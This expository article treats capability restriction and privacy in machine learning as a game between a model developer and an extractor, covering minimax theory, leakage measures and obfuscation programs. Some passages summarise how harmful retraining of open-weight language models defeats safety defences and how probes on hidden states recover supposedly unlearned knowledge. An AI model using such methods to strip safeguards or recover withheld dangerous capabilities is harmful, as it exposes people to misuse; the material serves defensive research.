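# Capability restriction as a game between a learner and an extractor

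## The contest between a learner and an extractor

Capability restriction is the practice of training or editing a machine-learning model so that it stays useful while giving away as little as possible of what its developer wants to withhold. The withheld item may be an attribute of the people whose data the model processes, a record from the training data, or a capability such as expert help with dangerous biology. Work on the problem spans privacy research, fair representation learning, concept erasure, machine unlearning and the study of open models that resist retraining. These fields use different terms, but the problem mostly has the same structure. One party produces a model, and another examines the finished model and tries to extract what was withheld. The first party's success depends on how much the second can extract.

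A hospital might train a language model on its patients' notes and the medical literature so that staff can summarise files and ask clinical questions. Someone who receives the model's numerical summary of a file should not be able to tell from it whether the patient has HIV (an attribute). Nobody should be able to recover the text of a particular discharge letter (a training record). And the model should not help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen (a capability), although the medical literature contains much of the relevant knowledge. The hospital is the learner, which moves first by fixing the model. The extractor moves second and tries to recover what the hospital meant to withhold. The extractor could be a criminal or an auditor checking the hospital's claims, and an auditor should try just as hard as a criminal would.

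### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A strategy is a full specification of what a player will do. The learner's strategy is a model θ, and the extractor's is a method a that turns whatever the extractor can see into a guess or a working capability. A payoff is the number a player tries to make large. Let f(θ, a) be the extractor's success, such as the probability that it recovers the secret. If the learner loses exactly what the extractor gains, the game is zero-sum and f alone gives both players' payoffs.

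A real learner also cares about usefulness, so it tries to minimise C(θ) + λf(θ, a), where C(θ) is the usefulness the model loses and λ is the weight the learner gives to leakage. The extractor cannot affect C(θ), so maximising f also maximises the whole sum, and the zero-sum analysis still applies.

It stops carrying over when the extractor has other concerns. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models with public weights, defines the extractor's payoff as the rate at which the altered model complies with harmful requests, minus a penalty if its general ability drops below a threshold, minus the cost of the attack. Such an extractor may pass up an attack that would work if it costs too much or weakens the model's general ability too much.

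A player's best response is the strategy that serves that player best given the other player's strategy. A pair (θ₀, a₀) is a Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the other, meaning that f(θ₀, a) ≤ f(θ₀, a₀) ≤ f(θ, a₀) for every θ and every a. Nash equilibrium is the natural solution when neither player sees the other's move.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first, and a follower observes the commitment and responds. A leader who expects a best response should judge each model by its worst case, φ(θ) = max_a f(θ, a), and choose the θ that minimizes φ. That model and the extractor's best response to it form the Stackelberg equilibrium, and its payoff, min_θ max_a f(θ, a), is the minimax value. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, note that this solution always exists if f is continuous and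 the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, for lists of numbers), but a Nash equilibrium may not. Their counterexample is f(x, y) = sin(x + y). The second player can always shift y to make the sine equal 1, and the first player can always shift x to make it equal −1, so for any pair of choices, at least one player could do better by changing.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over ordinary, "pure" strategies, and the players then care about average payoffs.

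A player in a zero-sum game never does worse by moving second and seeing the other player's move, so max_a min_θ f(θ, a) is always at most min_θ max_a f(θ, a). A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two are equal and the order of play doesn't matter. John von Neumann's original 1928 theorem requires that each player have finitely many pure strategies and be free to mix them. Irving Glicksberg's 1952 version extends this to infinitely many strategies, provided the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact. Without mixing, the usual requirement is that the payoff be convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, over compact convex sets. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so these theorems don't guarantee that a learner who settles on one particular network loses nothing by going first. Training also tends to find local solutions,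 which is a separate problem.

### Two boxes

The smallest game that shows all this has two boxes. The learner hides an item in the left or right box, the extractor opens one box, and the payoff f is the probability that the extractor finds the item.

If the extractor sees where the item goes, it opens that box and succeeds with probability 1, whichever box the learner picked, so the minimax value over pure strategies is 1. If the extractor must instead announce its box in advance, the learner uses the other one, and the extractor succeeds with probability 0. The order of play here determines whether the extractor succeeds.

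The learner can instead toss a weighted coin, hiding the item on the left with probability p. The extractor knows p but does not see the toss. Opening the left box succeeds with probability p and opening the right one with probability 1 − p, so the extractor's best response succeeds with the larger of these probabilities. The learner minimises this by setting p = 1/2, which limits the extractor to 1/2. If the extractor must announce its odds first, the same reasoning gives 1/2 again. The two values are equal, as von Neumann's theorem guarantees, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each box with probability 1/2.

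The same effect appears in machine learning. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) presents a toy classification problem in which an attacker may move each data point by up to 1 before the classifier labels it. Half the points are at 0 and belong to one class, and the rest are at −1 and +1 and belong to the other. Each of two simple classifiers mislabels a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack. A classifier that picks one of the two at random for each use mislabels only three quarters under attack, because the attacker has to push the points at 0 either left or right, and each direction causes only one of the two classifiers to err.

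### What a released model reveals

The result in the coin-toss case depends on the extractor knowing the odds but not seeing the toss. Some real defences have this property. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a system at Los Angeles airport that randomises police checkpoints and dog patrols. Someone who watches the terminals for a month can learn how often the dogs visit each one, but not where they will be the next morning.

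Publishing a model's weights is different. Suppose the hospital trained a hundred models, each of which buried the discharge letter in a different way, drew one by lot and released it. The extractor has no need of the odds, because it holds the draw. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, makes the general point: committing to a mixed strategy is a different thing from randomising over which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the result of the lottery before acting, and the leader gains nothing from having held one. The algebra is short. If μ is the learner's distribution over models and E_μ the average under it, the two situations are worth

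- min_μ max_a E_μ f(θ, a) when the extractor sees only the odds, and
- min_μ E_μ [max_a f(θ, a)] when it sees the draw.

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the second expression equals min_θ max_a f(θ, a), the value without randomising. The extractor's success in the two-box game rises from 1/2 back to 1, and the error rate under attack in the toy classification problem rises from 3/4 back to 1.

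That argument assumes that an extractor who holds the weights can find its best response to them. Cryptography relies on cases where this kind of assumption fails, since an attacker may see a ciphertext but be unable to recover the random key that produced it. A learner might get similar protection, but it would depend on the extractor having limited computing power, because the lottery alone would provide none.

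Randomness remains useful when the learner retains the model. A provider that answers queries over the internet can make a new random draw for each query. A phone that blurs its owner's position before sending it can do the same, because the observer sees the blurred position and has to guess the true one.

How much secrecy is worth varies enormously between games. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured it in a neighbouring contest, where an attacker makes imperceptible changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The defender deploys either an ordinary or a hardened classifier. The attacker cannot reach that classifier and prepares the image on a stand-in, again either ordinary or hardened. For one of the nine attacks they tried, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the classifier's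 error rates were these:

| | Ordinary classifier deployed | Hardened classifier deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stand-in | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened stand-in | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who must disclose its choice should deploy the hardened classifier and accept 36.41 percent. A defender who can keep its choice secret does best to deploy the ordinary classifier 21.53 percent of the time, which gives 36.07 percent, about a third of a percentage point lower. Across 18 combinations of attack and image collection, disclosure left the defender worse off in 11, and never by more than 1.04 points. The hardened classifier is close to the best choice whatever the attacker does, so revealing it does little harm, whereas a defence that depends on hiding something fails once the attacker knows where to look. The attacker in this experiment also learned only one bit about the defence, which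 classifier was deployed, while someone with the weights learns all of it.

Going first can be an advantage when the game is not zero-sum. Conitzer gives an example in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, row player first, are 1 and 1 for Up-Left, 3 and 0 for Up-Right, 0 and 0 for Down-Left, and 2 and 1 for Down-Right. If both move together, Up is always better for the row player, so the column player chooses Left and the row player gets 1. If the row player can visibly commit to Down, the column player switches to Right and the row player gets 2. Committing to a random choice that slightly favours Down still leads the column player to choose Right, and earns the row player almost 2.5 on average. A learner can similarly influence an extractor that cares how many resources an attack takes, since a model that is visibly hard to break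 may send it elsewhere, but this does not work on an extractor that cares only about getting the secret.

### Why the learner normally leads

Releasing an open-weight model sets the order of play. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe a defender who acts once, before publication, and an attacker who controls every later update to the weights, including how many there are. They applied six defences against harmful retraining to four open models and continued the same retraining attack for three passes through its data, at three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs regained harmful behaviour only by losing general ability. Still, a learner cannot counter the attack by training its defence for longer, because the extractor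 chooses its budget after seeing the result.

Privacy researchers reached the same view of the order of play earlier. In *Privacy Games*, Shokri (2014) observes that an adversary that infers a secret from obfuscated data has the advantage, because it can fit its inference to the mechanism that produced the data. A mechanism tuned against one inference algorithm therefore guarantees little, so the designer has to plan for the adversary's best response.

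Leader-follower and simultaneous games also differ in what a player must know. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a follower who observes the leader's strategy can respond well without knowing what the leader wants, while a player in a simultaneous game must work out the opponent's aims to predict its move. An extractor with a copy of the weights is like the follower, because it does not need to know why the hospital trained the model as it did.

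The Stackelberg model needs a rule for what the follower does when several options are equally good for it. Korzhyk and colleagues follow the usual convention that the follower picks the option that is best for the leader, because a small change to the leader's strategy can generally make the follower strictly prefer that option. *Decoy Direction Optimization* has the defender minimise its loss assuming the attacker picks whichever of its best responses is worst for the defender. This pessimistic rule is the safe one for bounding leakage, so the usual convention is questionable here.

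The learner does not always move first. Fenaux and colleagues class attacks as Stackelberg games when the attacker can read the target's parameters or query it, and as simultaneous games when the attacker must prepare everything on a stand-in for the target. A company that serves its model from its own computers can also respond after the extractor moves, by watching the queries, adding a filter and retraining, but it loses these options once it publishes the weights.

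### What the extractor sees and may do

A claim that a model withholds something means little unless it specifies the extractor. The table lists four levels of access, each including the powers of the one above it.

| Access | What the extractor sees | What it may do | What the learner has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers to its prompts, perhaps with token probabilities | Ask, rephrase and resample, up to a query limit | The withheld matter does not come out in answers |
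| A representation | The vector Z that the model computes from each input | Train a predictor on Z, using labelled examples of its own | No permitted predictor gains anything from Z |
| Full weights | Every parameter and every intermediate computation | Run the model offline without limit, read any layer, edit parameters | Nothing in any layer gives the matter away, with or without edits |
| Weights plus retraining | The same | Continue training on its own data for as long as its budget lasts | Relearning costs about as much as teaching a model that never had the knowledge |

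Each step down enlarges the extractor's set of strategies, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so the minimax value cannot fall. A defence that holds in one row therefore holds in the rows above it, but may fail in the rows below. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, defines similar levels for unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget. At the weakest level, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompting, which protects against extractors who see only outputs. At the strongest, neither outputs nor internal representations contain the material, and the defence holds even against someone with the weights. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the weakest level and calls the strongest an open challenge.

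### Hiding and removing

The ladder depends on distinguishing knowledge that is present, usable, or merely not shown, which the everyday word "forgetting" blurs. Knowledge is present in a model if some procedure, however much effort it takes, could recover it from the weights. It is usable if an extractor with a stated level of access and a stated budget can recover it. It is merely not shown if ordinary answers leave it out but an extractor with more access could still recover it. Hiding knowledge changes what the model shows or makes the knowledge harder to use, while removing it means that no procedure can recover it from the weights.

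Models' outputs reveal less than the models know, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and plausible wrong answers in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. It compares scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores that a linear classifier computes from its hidden states. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, the classifier's scores revealed more knowledge in every comparison, by a relative average of 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

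That is a warning to anyone who tests a restriction by sampling answers. But the classifier only had to recognise the right answer in a list where the experimenters had placed it, and an extractor without such a list would recover less.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model's hidden states can contain information that is completely absent from its outputs. The model's last layer takes a hidden vector R and computes a score for each possible next token, V = WR + b. A function called softmax then converts the scores to probabilities, which don't change if the same constant is added to every score. If every entry of Wv is the same number for some direction v, moving R along v changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A secret written along v therefore doesn't show in the outputs, but anyone who can read R can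 read it.

Their theorem covers the case where the entries of Wv are only approximately equal. If they differ from a common constant by at most ε, the information about the secret in the output, given the prompt, is at most ε²Var(μ), where μ is the average position along v for each value of the secret. The information in R is at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²), where N(μ) measures how spread out μ is and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. The first bound depends on the last layer and the second on the rest of the network, so a learner can reduce the first to zero without changing the second. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the prompt, which a deterministic network does not have, so the two formulas are best read as an idealisation, but the geometric point does not depend on them.

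None of this proves that actual unlearning methods work by hiding information, so Reisizadeh and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer of unlearned models, using some of the supposedly forgotten questions, and tested it on others. The decoders recovered substantial information on three standard benchmarks. For one question whose correct answer was 2005, a model treated with a common unlearning method answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave 2005.

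Removal can be defined clearly for training records. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for reserving the word "unlearning" for procedures whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the records in question. Refusal training, output filters, edits that overwrite a fact and methods that scramble internal activations all fail that definition, whatever their practical merits. A retrained model may still answer some of the forbidden questions partly right by inference from everything else it learned. A model that refuses them all scores "better" but differs more from the retrained one. Because an extractor can often get some information even from a model that never saw the records, removal should be measured against that amount rather than zero.

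The benchmark is hard to reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may make the model less useful. It adds that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, and presents suppression as the pragmatic alternative.

The problem is harder for capabilities, because no list of records defines them. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should also lose the broadly relevant chemistry, and they treat the answer as a policy choice. Whatever the choice, an extractor in the bottom row of the table can use its own textbooks to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. No restriction can push such an extractor's success below what the same data and computing power would achieve on a clean model. The learner can still affect how much less data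 and computing power the extractor needs when it starts from the restricted model instead of a clean one.

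## How leakage to an extractor is measured

Researchers compute the extractor's payoff f(θ, a) in many ways. Each method relies on assumptions about what the extractor wants, what it already knows and how much computing power it has, so the same model can leak by one measure and not by another.

A small example shows the differences. A bit A is 1 if a patient has HIV and 0 otherwise. The extractor sees only a bit Z, which matches A 90 percent of the time. Information theorists call a rule like this for turning A into Z a channel. For now, we assume that half the patients have HIV.

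### Guesses, probabilities and distances

An extractor that sees Z should guess that A equals Z, and it will be right with probability 0.9. Without Z it would be right half the time, and a sensible measure has to account for this base rate. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) divides the gain in probability by the largest gain possible, giving (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Both figures assume an extractor that knows exactly how A and Z are related and aims only to guess A correctly.

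If only 1 percent of the patients have HIV, always guessing "no" is right 99 percent of the time. Seeing Z = 1 raises the probability of HIV from 1 to 8.3 percent, which isn't enough to change the best guess. Both measures therefore fall to zero, even though Z leaks information about the patient.

Advantage avoids this problem. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest gap between an extractor's true positive rate and its false positive rate, over a stated class of extractors. In the example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, however rare HIV is. If the class contains the opposite of every extractor in it, the advantage also equals one minus the smallest sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For a balanced bit, the best accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2.

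Advantage is an average over patients, so a release that fully exposes 1 percent of them and reveals nothing about the rest has an advantage of only 0.01. Some researchers therefore prefer to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

An extractor may also output a probability rather than a guess. It is then usually scored by logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest average loss without Z is the entropy H(A), which is 1 bit for a balanced attribute. With Z it is the conditional entropy H(A|Z), here 0.47 bits. The difference is the mutual information I(A; Z), here 0.53 bits. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022) interpret it in *Bottlenecks CLUB* as the extractor's average gain from seeing Z.

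Conditional entropy also limits how accurately an extractor can guess A. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the extractor's only information about A is Z, it must err with probability at least H/(2 log₂(6/H)), where H = H(A|Z). In the example, this bound is 6.4 percent, and the lowest achievable error rate is 10 percent.

For some secrets a near miss is almost as bad as a hit. The expected inference error, which Shokri calls distortion privacy, is the average distance between the secret and the extractor's estimate, for a distance function that the user chooses. If π(s) is the probability of secret s, p(z|s) the release rule and q(ŝ|z) the extractor's rule for producing an estimate ŝ, the error is

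Σ_s π(s) Σ_z p(z|s) Σ_ŝ q(ŝ|z) d(ŝ, s).

The extractor chooses q to make this small. If every wrong guess counts as distance 1, the example gives 0.1. For a phone's location, the distance could be in metres.

Mutual information and expected error can both make a serious leak look harmless. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses a release that, with equal probability, either publishes a string of fair coin tosses unchanged or flips every bit. The extractor's best estimate gets half the bits wrong on average, the same as if it had seen nothing. But the original string must be either the published one or its flipped version, so the extractor can recover it in at most two guesses.

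A system can have slightly lower mutual information with a secret than another system does and still be far more likely to give an extractor the whole secret. In an example due to Geoffrey Smith, the secret is a random 80-bit key. The first system reveals the whole key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. The mutual information is 10.17 bits for the first system and 11 bits for the second, but an extractor gets the whole key at least one time in eight from the first and one time in 2⁶⁹ from the second.

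### An extractor whose target is unknown

All of these measures need a named target, and a designer often doesn't know what the extractor is after. Maximal leakage covers this case. Issa and colleagues let the extractor want any discrete quantity U whose connection with Z runs entirely through the input X. They compare its best chance of guessing U from Z with its best chance of guessing U blind, and take the largest ratio over all such U:

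L(X→Z) = sup_U log₂ [ Pr(the best guess of U from Z is right) / max_u P(U = u) ].

Although there are infinitely many possible targets, the leakage has a simple form, log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x). For the noisy HIV bit, where X is A, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9, so the leakage is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. For Smith's two systems, the leakage is about 77 bits and 11 bits, which puts them in the right order.

The formula depends on which inputs are possible but not on how common they are, so the leakage stays at 0.85 bits when only 1 percent of the patients have HIV. Z then doesn't help anyone guess A, but it can help the extractor guess whose file it is looking at. Suppose there are 100 patients, one of them with HIV. A blind guess is right 1 percent of the time. If the extractor names the patient with HIV when Z = 1 and some other patient when Z = 0, it is right 1.8 percent of the time. This is a case of the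 construction in the proof, which splits common inputs into rarer pieces until every piece is about equally hard to guess.

A leakage of ℓ bits therefore means that seeing Z multiplies any extractor's chance of guessing anything about X by at most 2^ℓ. Issa and colleagues show that the formula stays the same if the extractor picks its target after seeing Z, makes several guesses or needs only an approximate answer. Stadler and colleagues prove that useful representations generally leak more than their task requires, using a conditional version of the measure that counts only what Z reveals beyond the task label Y.

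### Differential privacy

Maximal leakage averages over what the extractor might see, while differential privacy constrains every possible output. In the local version defined in *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025), a release rule has parameter ε if changing the input never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. The standard rule for a single bit is randomised response, which reports the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The HIV example is this rule with ε = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

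By Bayes' rule, seeing Z multiplies the odds of HIV by at most 9, regardless of the extractor's prior beliefs or computing power. Odds of 1 to 99 become at most 9 to 99, which is the 8.3 percent above. But the guarantee is relative, and as Shokri points out, users can't tell from it how close an extractor's estimate will come to their secret, because that also depends on what has already leaked.

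The two measures differ most on rare outcomes. Suppose a system publishes A once in a million times and otherwise publishes a blank. No finite ε describes this system, but its maximal leakage is only about 1.4 millionths of a bit. That is acceptable if the designer can tolerate a rare total failure. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes a pointwise variant of maximal leakage for a single observed output, which would be more informative to a patient whose status the system published.

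With the noisy bit, the measures compare as follows. All of them assume unlimited computing power.

| Measure | Half have HIV | 1 percent have HIV | What the extractor wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over base rate (log ratio) | 0.85 bits | 0 bits | A correct guess at A |
| Advantage | 0.8 | 0.8 | To tell the two groups apart |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.025 bits | Good probabilities for A |
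| Expected inference error | 0.1 | 0.01 | An estimate close to A |
| Maximal leakage | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits | A correct guess at anything related to A |
| Local differential privacy (ε) | 2.2 | 2.2 | Any shift in the odds, from any output |

The original version of differential privacy compares only databases that differ in one record. The local version compares every pair of inputs. This difference explains why two findings only appear to conflict: Razeghi and colleagues write that differential privacy gives no guarantee on average or maximum information leakage, while Issa and colleagues find that the local version bounds maximal leakage. In the database version, changing 50 records can change an output's probability by a factor of e^(50ε), so a good guarantee for each patient may do little to hide an outbreak that affected 50 of them.

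### What later processing can add

A learner usually can't foresee what others will do with a representation Z, but a bound on the leakage from Z covers every classifier or report later built from Z alone. By the data-processing inequality, if someone computes W from Z alone, perhaps with fresh randomness, then I(A; W) ≤ I(A; Z). Maximal leakage, the advantage of an unlimited extractor and the ε of local differential privacy can't rise either. For example, if a second system flips the noisy HIV bit again with probability 10 percent, the best accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.82 and the mutual information from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

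The inequality applies only to an extractor that sees one noisy copy of A and has no other source of information, such as a key. If the hospital releases three independently noisy copies, a majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time, which doesn't violate the inequality.

### Information that is present but unusable

Suppose the hospital gives each file a random serial number R and publishes R together with A ⊕ F_k(R). F_k is a pseudorandom function with a fixed secret key k, so no efficient program without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. The symbol ⊕ means the hospital flips A when F_k(R) is 1 and leaves it unchanged when F_k(R) is 0.

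Anyone with the key can compute F_k(R), undo the flip and read A without error. The mutual information between the attribute and the release is one bit, because the calculation treats the key as a known part of the channel. An efficient extractor without the key learns essentially nothing about A, because if it could guess A noticeably better than chance, it could also tell F_k from coin tosses, which contradicts the assumption about F_k. An extractor with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possible key against enough files whose HIV status it already knew.

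*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string has only k bits of Shannon entropy, but for observers limited to polynomial time its entropy is nearly n bits. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, though modern cryptography relies on conjectures of this kind. In practice, a learner's concern is usually where the key is, because the extractor has the key if it is in weights that the hospital publishes.

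Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class V of predictors, each of which turns Z into probabilities for A and may also ignore Z. Let H_V(A) be the lowest average logarithmic loss that V can achieve without Z, and H_V(A|Z) the lowest with it. The usable information is

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class of predictors, the value can be much lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may contain much information about a label in such a highly nonlinear form that a limited predictor can use little of it.

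Guardedness means that the usable information is zero or close to it. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call a representation guarded if I_V is below a chosen threshold. *LEACE* (2023), which develops a method for guarding against linear predictors, extends the idea to other losses by requiring that no predictor in the class do better than the best constant prediction.

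The data-processing inequality fails for usable information, because processing data can make more of its information usable. Suppose Z is two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, whose product is +1 exactly when the patient has HIV. No linear predictor has a lower logarithmic loss on this pair than a constant predictor, but a linear predictor given the product is perfect. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a later classifier can expose a guarded attribute in this way. Measured leakage also depends on the choice of loss, since a linear threshold on the original numbers can classify three of the four possible pairs correctly.

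The choice of V also matters. If V contains all efficient programs, one of them has the hospital's key written into it. Since I_V uses the best predictor in V, the masked attribute would again count as one full bit. Salem and colleagues describe the same problem in security definitions that range over all adversaries, because some adversary always has the right answer built in. Cryptographers deal with it by drawing the secret at random after fixing the adversary. Another option, mentioned by Finzi and colleagues, is to limit V to models that a given training procedure can reach.

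Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that, with n labelled examples, the estimate is within 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/η)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2η. Here R measures how easily the class of predictors fits random noise, and B bounds the magnitude of the predicted log-probabilities. For typical classes, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n. But the theorem assumes that the experimenter finds the best predictor in the class, so a neural network that fails to extract an attribute may just be badly trained.

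### Two kinds of privacy game

Shokri uses "privacy game" to mean a Stackelberg game, while cryptographers use it to mean an experiment in which a challenger follows fixed instructions. Because the challenger has no preferences, the experiment has no equilibrium to find, and its result is the probability that the adversary wins.

Salem and colleagues use such an experiment to define membership inference, the task of telling whether a record was in a model's training data:

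1. The challenger draws n training records from a distribution D.
2. It tosses a fair coin. On heads it picks a record at random from the training set, and on tails it draws a fresh one from D.
3. It trains the model on the training set.
4. The adversary receives the model, the chosen record, the training algorithm, D and n, and guesses how the coin landed.

The adversary's advantage is twice its probability of being right, minus one. An experiment of this kind can supply the payoff for a strategic game in which the learner chooses the training algorithm and the extractor chooses the adversary.

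Small changes to the game's rules can matter a lot. If the challenger picks the record at random, the result describes an average person's exposure, whereas an adversary that picks its own record can target the most exposed one. Some versions ensure that the fresh record isn't in the training set, which can give an adversary an advantage without looking at the model. For example, if one record makes up half of D, it will almost certainly be in the training set and so will rarely be the fresh record. An adversary can then guess "member" whenever it sees that record and get an advantage of nearly 1/2.

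Training with differential privacy limits the advantage to at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), where δ is a small allowance for violations of the e^ε limit. With ε = ln 9 and δ = 0, the advantage is at most 0.8, which is the advantage in the noisy-bit example. Salem and colleagues show that protection against the differential privacy adversary also protects against membership inference, inferring attributes of training records, and reconstructing those records. It doesn't protect against property inference, where the adversary wants a fact about the training distribution. For example, a hospital could protect every patient's record this way and still reveal what share of its patients have HIV.

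## Data obfuscation games that can be solved exactly

Most contests between a learner and an extractor are too complicated to solve, but an ordinary computer can find the equilibrium in a few of them. The best-studied examples come from data obfuscation, where someone adds noise to data before sharing them. For instance, a phone may send a restaurant finder a slightly wrong location so that the company running it can't tell exactly where the owner is.

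### The privacy game and its linear program

In Shokri's privacy game, the learner is the phone and the extractor is anyone who sees what it sends. The game uses the four quantities that define the expected inference error: the prior π(s) over the true value s, which both players know; the learner's release rule p(o|s), where o is what the phone sends; the extractor's inference rule q(ŝ|o), which it chooses knowing p; and the distance d(ŝ, s) between the guess and the truth. The game adds a utility loss c(o, s), which measures how much worse the service is when the phone sends o and the truth is s.

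The learner wants the release rule that loses the least utility while keeping the extractor's expected error at or above some level d_m, even when the extractor responds as well as it can. This is a two-level problem, because the learner's constraint contains the extractor's optimisation. If one player's rule is fixed, the other's problem is a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, and standard software solves it reliably. But the learner can't check its constraint without knowing the extractor's best response, which depends on the learner's rule.

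Shokri gets out of this circle by considering one observation at a time. If the extractor sees o and guesses ŝ, this adds Σ_s π(s) p(o|s) d(ŝ, s) to its expected error. Randomising between guesses would give an average of such sums, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the extractor may as well always make the single best guess. The learner can therefore introduce one new variable x(o) for each observation, to stand for the error under that best guess, and require that x(o) not exceed the sum for any possible guess. The extractor's rule q then drops out of the problem:

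minimise Σ_{s,o} π(s) p(o|s) c(o, s)

subject to

- x(o) ≤ Σ_s π(s) p(o|s) d(ŝ, s) for every o and every ŝ,
- Σ_o x(o) ≥ d_m,
- p(o|s) ≥ 0 and Σ_o p(o|s) = 1 for every s.

The variable x(o) is at most the extractor's true error at o, so any rule that meets these constraints guarantees an error of d_m. The prior, the costs and the distances are fixed, so the unknowns p and x appear only linearly and a single linear program solves the game.

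### Two secrets

Suppose the phone's owner is at home with probability 0.8 and at a clinic with probability 0.2. The phone reports "home" or "clinic". A wrong report costs 1 and a right one 0, and likewise a wrong guess counts as distance 1. Let a be the probability of reporting "clinic" from home, and b the probability of reporting "home" from the clinic. The expected cost is 0.8a + 0.2b, and the constraints on the new variables are

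- x(home) ≤ 0.2b and x(home) ≤ 0.8(1 − a),
- x(clinic) ≤ 0.8a and x(clinic) ≤ 0.2(1 − b).

Adding the bounds 0.2b and 0.8a shows that the extractor's error can't exceed the cost. An extractor that takes every report at face value is wrong exactly when the report is wrong, so the cost must be at least as large as the error the learner demands. Adding 0.2b and 0.2(1 − b) shows that the error can't exceed 0.2 either, because the extractor can always ignore the phone and guess "home", which is wrong one time in five. The learner can achieve any demand up to 0.2 at a cost equal to the demand. For larger demands the program has no solution, however much noise the learner adds.

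The linear program can have more than one optimal rule and may return any of them. To force an error of 0.2, the phone can report "home" every time, or it can always report the clinic truthfully and report "clinic" a quarter of the time from home. Both rules misreport the location with probability 0.2. Always reporting "home" reveals nothing. Under the second rule, a report of "clinic" raises the probability of the clinic from 20 to 50 percent, a report of "home" proves that the owner is at home, and the extractor's advantage is 0.75. Expected error doesn't reflect this difference because even at 50 percent the extractor gains nothing by switching its guess from "home" to "clinic". A learner who wants to prevent this leak has to add a constraint that rules out the second rule.

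### Three hundred locations

Differential privacy can serve as that constraint. Shokri uses a version in which p(o|s) can be at most e^(ε·distance) times p(o|s′), where distance is measured between the secrets s and s′, so nearby secrets must be harder to tell apart than distant ones. For a fixed ε, this constraint is linear in p, so it fits into the same program. The learner can demand a minimum error (Shokri's "distortion privacy"), a differential privacy guarantee, or both.

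Shokri compared the three on the location traces of 10 people in a 15 by 8 km area around Lausanne, divided into 300 cells. Each person's own record of visits supplied the prior. The extractor's error was the distance in kilometres between its guess and the true location. The utility loss was the probability that the phone reported the wrong cell. For each of several values of ε, Shokri found the differentially private rule with the lowest utility loss and measured the best possible extractor's error against it. Shokri then found the rule with the lowest utility loss that guaranteed the same error without requiring differential privacy.

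In these tests, the rule with only the error guarantee lost much less utility than the differentially private rule, while the joint rule lost the same amount as the differentially private one. When Shokri set the two guarantees independently, the error under the joint rule equaled the larger of the errors under the two separate rules, and the joint rule again lost no more utility than differential privacy alone.

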